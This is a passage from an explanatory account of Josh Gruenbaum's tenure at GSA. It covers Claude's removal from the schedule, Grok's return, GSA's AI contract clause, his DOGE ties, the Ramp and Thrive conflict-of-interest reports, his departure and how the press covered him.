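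The Washington ruling concerns the Pentagon's purchases, so it does not by itself let GSA remove Claude again. Whether GSA can do so depends on the San Francisco case, where the government's appeal was still open in October. The appeals court had put that case on hold until the Washington case was decided. If the appeals court reversed Lin's judgment, the legal obstacle to removing Claude would disappear.

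### How much was up to Gruenbaum

In both cases Gruenbaum carried out a decision he attributed to the White House. He could hardly refuse, since the president appoints the administrator he worked under. He seems to have had more say in matters the White House had not yet taken up. GSA's leaders courted xAI in June 2025 without any known instruction, and someone at the agency took Grok off the schedule that summer. The August email shows that the White House could easily undo such a choice.

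GSA acted against Claude within about eight hours of Trump's post. The timing of Grok's return is less clear. The 42-cent deal came roughly a month after the email, but the email was only a request for a listing on the schedule, which GSA may have restored sooner.

The two decisions also received very different scrutiny. Trump named Anthropic in public and gave his reasons, so Anthropic had something to challenge in court, and judges have since examined the government's conduct in detail. The instruction about Grok became public only through a leak. Nobody lost a contract because of it, so it is hard to see who could have sued. A competitor would also have struggled to get a hearing at GAO, as Ask Sage did. The only official check on record is GSA's own testing.

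Claude's removal set back Gruenbaum's idea of "market tension", since it left agencies with one fewer supplier. It also showed that an agency that depends on one chatbot can lose it to a political dispute it has no part in, even if the price never rises. The debate about $1 prices had mostly overlooked this risk. HHS lost Claude in an evening because of another department's argument about weapons and surveillance.

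### GSA's AI contract terms

On 6 March 2026, a week after removing Claude, GSA published draft contract terms that would have given civilian agencies what the Pentagon had wanted from Anthropic. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a contractor would grant the government an irrevocable licence to use its AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that the clause would also override any conflicting commercial terms, including the vendor's own safety policies. A company that forbade mass surveillance, for example, could not have enforced the ban against an agency whose surveillance was legal. The draft came from FAS, which Gruenbaum still ran, but it is unclear whether he contributed to the wording.

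Two other parts of the draft worried contractors. One banned AI components that foreign entities had made, developed or controlled. The other made contractors responsible for their suppliers' compliance. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that the AI developer behind its tool followed every provision, although its only agreement with that developer is a standard online contract it cannot negotiate.

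GSA had planned to add the clause to the schedule in its next update and gave companies two weeks to comment. On 19 March, after requests from industry, it dropped that plan and extended the comment deadline to 3 April, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

GSA issued a revised draft of the clause in June, after Gruenbaum had left. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes it as a retreat from the sweeping licence. The draft replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for models from US-incorporated companies. It would also require GSA to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a breach before terminating for cause. Anthropic had received no such notice in February, though its case arose from a presidential order rather than a breach of contract.

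The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence in August but still thought some terms were unworkable. PSC (2026) singled out the duty to pass obligations down to the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that builds a product on Meta's Llama, for instance, can do little to make Meta accept GSA's terms. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also feared the clause might exclude open-source AI. They also had problems with its "unbiased AI principles", which come from Trump's order against "woke" AI. Gruenbaum had told companies a year earlier to expect such demands.

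GSA issued the final terms around 1 October 2026. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that they were a deviation, a departure from GSA's standard buying regulations that can take effect before formal rulemaking. The terms took effect on 19 October and include some changes that industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. Will (2026) found in *‘Hallelujah’* that some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. They may get another chance to change it during the formal rulemaking, which is still to come.

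## Ties to DOGE, the conflict-of-interest reports and his departure

By the time Gruenbaum passed on the instruction about Grok in August 2025, the White House had put a new chief over him at GSA, apparently to reduce DOGE's influence there. Gruenbaum had close ties to DOGE's leaders but stayed on as commissioner for almost eight more months. He had also invested in one of the venture capital firm Thrive Capital's funds, and during this period reporters looked into his dealings with companies the firm backed.

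### DOGE's base at GSA

GSA manages contracts, technology and buildings for other agencies, so a small DOGE team based there could look for cuts across the government. Musk visited GSA within days of the inauguration, and several of his longtime associates got jobs there, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department deputy Michael Rigas tapped as acting GSA head*. ProPublica reported in April 2025 that DOGE had in effect made GSA its headquarters, and that its staff had brought in beds and dressers to stay overnight.

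Michigan Public (2025) reported that Steve Davis, Musk's deputy, ran DOGE's daily operations from the same building. Davis also advised GSA's leaders. He was a special government employee, which, according to Fortune (2025), let him remain chief executive of Musk's tunnelling company but limited him to 130 days of government work a year.

Gruenbaum's formal post was at GSA, and his ties to DOGE were mainly through his colleagues and methods. GSA (2025) announced his appointment together with that of Thomas Shedd as one of his deputies. The press has placed both men in Musk's circle. Gruenbaum said in March 2025 that the job let him take a DOGE-like approach to cutting costs, according to Jewish Insider's *Josh Gruenbaum’s rapid rise from overseeing federal contracting to dealmaking* (2026). Some later headlines called him a "DOGE official", which blurs the difference between working for DOGE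 and working closely with it.

He did not always act in Musk's interest. The Wall Street Journal reported that when Trump and Musk fell out in June 2025, Gruenbaum asked several agencies about their contracts with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Trump's aides were discussing ending some of these contracts but found that most were vital. Two months later, Gruenbaum was pressing his staff to restore Musk's chatbot to the schedule. He seems to have followed the White House's lead both times.

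### Davis's departure and DOGE's "new leaders"

The White House announced on 29 May 2025 that Davis was leaving. Politico reported in July that he had carried on, and The Daily Beast's *Musk’s DOGE Goon Planned Mutiny After He Was Dismissed* gives a detailed summary. In June the White House personnel office told DOGE's leaders to stop communicating with Davis, but he kept running meetings on the sixth floor of GSA's building, "like it was business as usual", according to one person. He was also planning a second phase of DOGE in which its staff would work more closely with cabinet secretaries.

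Some employees asked DOGE's general counsel, Austin Raynor, about Davis's position, and Raynor confirmed that Davis no longer worked for the government. Davis then sent three allies to assess the loyalty of DOGE's staff and installed them as its new leaders, according to Politico's sources. The three were Ehikian, Gruenbaum and Anthony Armstrong, a former Morgan Stanley banker who had helped Musk buy Twitter. One person told Politico that they claimed to have the backing of Vice President JD Vance and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, but "were bluffing".

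A Trump administration official denied the account, saying the three had not assessed anyone's loyalty and had never claimed authority from the White House.

The account and the denial both come from unnamed people, so it is hard to choose between them. NOTUS's *Many of Musk’s DOGE Allies Have Left the Trump Administration* reports that the Office of Personnel Management, where Armstrong had been a senior adviser, confirmed that he left in April. His departure doesn't disprove Politico's version, since Davis had no government job by June either, but it makes it less clear what authority Armstrong could have had. It is also unclear whether Gruenbaum accepted the role. By January 2026, Nextgov/FCW was describing the episode more cautiously, writing that Davis had "sought for" Gruenbaum to help lead DOGE.

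### Rigas takes over

On 21 July 2025, a week after Politico's article, Michael Rigas told GSA's staff that he was their new acting administrator. Rigas had worked at GSA before and had run the Office of Personnel Management in Trump's first term. He kept his job as a deputy secretary of state, and Ehikian stayed on as his deputy at GSA. Two employees told Nextgov/FCW that some colleagues saw the change as fallout from DOGE.

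Rigas's next moves support that reading. According to an employee in Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE and other day 1 Trump appointees head for the exits*, he brought in about ten officials and put them where DOGE had been strongest. Politico counted nine, most of them with ties to Rigas and to Trump's first administration, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Is Purging Elon Musk’s Mark on Government*. Michael Peters, who had become head of GSA's buildings division the same week Gruenbaum was appointed, resigned at the end of July. A GSA spokesperson said that everyone involved was "working collaboratively", but a source close to DOGE told Politico that DOGE had "lost all remaining influence".

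That went too far. A year later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a Transportation Department employee who said that an "exceptional number" of DOGE staff were still working quietly in government. Gruenbaum also kept much of his influence. An employee said in late July that he and Ehikian had not been in the office for some days, but Politico reported in early August that they were still leading OneGov. Gruenbaum's email about Grok shows that he was still giving orders in late August. In November, Politico reported that he had been involved in negotiating the government's AI deals. This is some of the best evidence that he did more than promote them, though it doesn't establish who set the prices.

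Gruenbaum probably kept his job partly because OneGov carried out Trump's own order to consolidate purchasing, so the White House could remove DOGE's people and still want the programme. FedScoop reported that Ehikian left in early September to run C3 AI, a company that sells AI software to businesses and government. His departure made Gruenbaum the most senior of GSA's original leaders still working on OneGov.

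### Ramp and the charge-card programme

The first conflict-of-interest reports concerned payment cards. Ramp is a New York company that sells corporate charge cards and AI software for analysing business spending. Four days before Trump's inauguration, it published a 4,000-word post on tackling wasteful government spending. It appeared to have no federal contracts at the time. ProPublica reported on 17 April 2025 that Ramp executives had at least four private meetings with Trump's appointees at GSA within his first three months in office, and that Gruenbaum organised some of them.

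Ramp was hoping for a share of SmartPay, the programme that gives federal employees Visa and Mastercard cards for travel, fuel and office supplies. The $700 billion figure often attached to SmartPay is the value of the payments it is expected to handle over its lifetime. The two banks that run it, U.S. Bank and Citibank, have earned hundreds of millions of dollars in fees. GSA was planning a pilot worth up to $25 million, which could have let a new company into the programme.

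GSA asked companies for ideas for the pilot on 20 March 2025 and gave them less than seven business days to reply. It planned to use a commercial solutions opening, a procedure that lets an agency choose a supplier faster and with fewer controls. An industry source told ProPublica that before the request came out, Ramp had been asking about the special bank numbers needed to process government payments. A source inside GSA and a former official called Ramp the favourite.

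GSA said it "refutes any suggestion of unfair or preferential contracting practices". It described its talks with "multiple" vendors as market research and declined to say whether it had already chosen Ramp. Procurement experts agreed that consulting industry before a large change is good practice, as long as the agency treats companies evenly and leaves the process to professional contracting officers.

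GSA's defence is weak on both conditions. Some companies that had answered an earlier request for ideas at the end of the Biden administration told ProPublica they heard nothing back, while Ramp was meeting political appointees. Scott Amey, general counsel of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said this went against the safeguards that keep agencies from awarding contracts "based on who you know".

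The need to overhaul SmartPay was also disputed. Sources inside GSA said Gruenbaum and Ehikian arrived convinced that fraud and waste in the government's payment programmes were causing huge losses. In February 2025 GSA put a temporary $1 limit on government cards, which reportedly left some researchers at the National Institutes of Health unable to buy materials. A 2017 GAO audit had found "little evidence of potential fraud" in small purchases. More recent audits found that officials did not always use the anti-fraud tools they had, so there was a case for tighter controls, though a much weaker one than the new leaders made.

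On 9 May Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, asked GSA for its communications with Ramp, a list of their meetings and an explanation of how it would choose a supplier. His letter, published by House Oversight Democrats (2025), repeats the claim that Gruenbaum arranged some of the meetings. Connolly relied on ProPublica for this, so the letter doesn't independently confirm it. As a member of the minority party, he could not compel GSA to hand over the documents.

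In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Gruenbaum had asked Ramp's representatives whether the company could handle GSA's business but had not asked rival bidders the same question, which might have broken federal contracting rules. GSA's deputy general counsel looked into the matter. A GSA official told the newspaper that Gruenbaum had recused himself from the procurement, had not advocated for Ramp specifically, and had believed the contracting process was over when he asked the question.

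If that is right, Gruenbaum got the timing wrong and was not trying to help one bidder. But recusing himself from the procurement would not settle the earlier complaint, because the meetings ProPublica described took place before GSA opened the pilot to companies. The deputy general counsel's conclusion is unclear, and there is no known public finding that Gruenbaum broke any rule. Edward Forst, who became GSA's administrator after Rigas served as acting head, rejected the Ramp contract.

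### The Thrive investment and Databricks

ProPublica and Connolly had both noted that Ramp's investors included Thrive Capital, founded by Joshua Kushner, the brother of Trump's son-in-law Jared, but neither mentioned that Gruenbaum had money in Thrive. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that he had invested between $100,001 and $250,000 in a Thrive fund in March 2025, the month GSA asked for ideas for the card pilot. That range is a standard bracket on federal financial disclosure forms, so the figure probably comes from a document.

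Officials generally may not take part in government decisions that affect their own investments, and they usually comply by recusing themselves. Whether Gruenbaum could have profited depends on which companies his particular fund held. Even if it held Ramp, a $25 million pilot would have added very little to the value of a stake that size, though a larger share of SmartPay could have been worth far more to the company. Rival bidders would have had reason to complain about unequal treatment whether or not he stood to gain.

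The Journal also reported that FAS awarded a contract in January 2026 to Databricks, a data and AI company that Thrive had backed. Thrive was one of five investors that led a $1 billion funding round for Databricks in September 2025, according to Gunderson Dettmer (2025), the law firm that represented Thrive. The round valued Databricks at more than $100 billion. According to the Journal's headline, Gruenbaum had "discussed contracts" for companies backed by Thrive, but it is unclear what part, if any, he had in awarding this one. GSA's reply about recusal concerned Ramp, not Databricks.

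Thrive has also invested in OpenAI. None of the available accounts connects Gruenbaum's investment to the $1 deal for ChatGPT.

### How he left

From October 2025, Gruenbaum spent more and more time on diplomacy over Gaza and Ukraine, working with Jared Kushner and Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff while still running FAS. A GSA spokesperson said "many officials serve in multiple roles", according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA’s procurement chief is attending negotiations for Ukraine and Gaza* (2026).

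He had already taken on work beyond purchasing, as a member of the administration's task force on antisemitism. In that role he favoured using federal contracts to pressure universities, and told the New Yorker that "it is a privilege to do business with the federal government."

FAS was short-staffed, having lost more than 300 contracting employees over the previous year while taking on more of the government's buying. Contractors were waiting up to five months for GSA to process contract modifications, according to a watchdog report that Nextgov/FCW cited. The $1 AI deals were also contract modifications, but GSA seems to have added Claude and cut its price within about six weeks, so it could evidently act quickly on deals it cared about.

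GSA confirmed on 17 April 2026 that Gruenbaum was no longer commissioner. Forst's email to staff, which Federal News Network obtained, named Laura Stanton as acting commissioner and did not mention Gruenbaum. The Wall Street Journal reported that Forst had asked him to resign, while Gruenbaum told the newspaper that he had already planned to leave; these accounts may both be true. Few people in federal procurement were surprised, because he had been working mostly on foreign affairs for at least six months. It is unclear whether the Ramp inquiry had anything to do with Forst's request.

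Gruenbaum stayed at GSA as a senior adviser until May while on assignment to the White House, although Nextgov/FCW's *Gruenbaum heading for the exit from GSA* (2026) described him as leaving the government. In late April, sources told Politico that the White House had taken him off most of his foreign-policy work, and they blamed self-promotion and an abrasive manner, according to The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Aide Is Mysteriously Sidelined as White House Splits*. A White House spokesperson said he would "continue to advance the President's agenda" at the Board of Peace, the body Trump set up to oversee the rebuilding of Gaza. Jewish Insider's *Josh Gruenbaum, ex-head of the Federal Acquisition Service and international negotiator* (2026) reported that by June he had left government and was about to join an investment firm, but remained an unpaid adviser to the board. He declined to comment.

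Stanton had worked at GSA for almost 29 years, having joined as a management intern in 1997, whereas Gruenbaum had no experience of the agency before he became commissioner. Several former GSA executives praised her selection. She ran FAS for more than six months. On 4 November 2026, GSA gave the permanent post to Jennifer Hill, a former banking executive who had joined the agency that February, as Robles reported. Federal News Network's *GSA fills two key leadership positions* (2026) covered both her appointment and Mark Weiss's as head of the buildings division.

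### How the press covered him

The procurement press judged Gruenbaum mainly by the changes he made. When he left, Nextgov/FCW pointed to his reviews of consultants and resellers and to GSA's larger role in government purchasing, and Federal News Network also gave him some credit for OneGov. Neither article mentioned DOGE or Ramp, although the Journal had reported the Ramp inquiry two months earlier. The warmest coverage was Wash100's *Josh Gruenbaum*, a profile full of praise for his "big, bold initiatives". Wash100 is an award for prominent people in government contracting that Gruenbaum had won that year, so the profile partly advertised the award.

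Some trade reporters were more critical. Nextgov/FCW, for example, covered his ties to DOGE and the staff losses at FAS. But the trade press relied heavily on GSA for evidence of success, such as the agency's own estimates of OneGov's savings. GSA was an open and identifiable source, but it had an interest in reporting high savings.

Investigative reporters focused more on whom he met and whose instructions he followed. Their strongest evidence is documents, such as the Grok email WIRED obtained and GSA's public request for ideas on the card pilot. ProPublica also quoted named experts, including Amey and Sonny Hashmi, a former FAS commissioner who defended SmartPay. These experts could explain how a procurement should work but had no evident first-hand knowledge of what Gruenbaum had said to Ramp.

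ProPublica relied mostly on unnamed sources for its reporting on GSA and Ramp. One senior GSA official asked for anonymity for fear of retribution, which is believable at an agency that had been laying off staff. The meetings are fairly well supported, because GSA defended its contacts with vendors as market research and did not deny that they took place. The claim that GSA had already settled on Ramp is weaker, because it came from people describing what they had heard or inferred inside the agency, and Ramp did not get the contract.

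Politico's story about Davis is the hardest to check because it depends on private conversations among a few people, and the administration official who denied it was also anonymous. GSA's records of meetings and emails could settle some of these questions, and Connolly had asked for the ones about Ramp.
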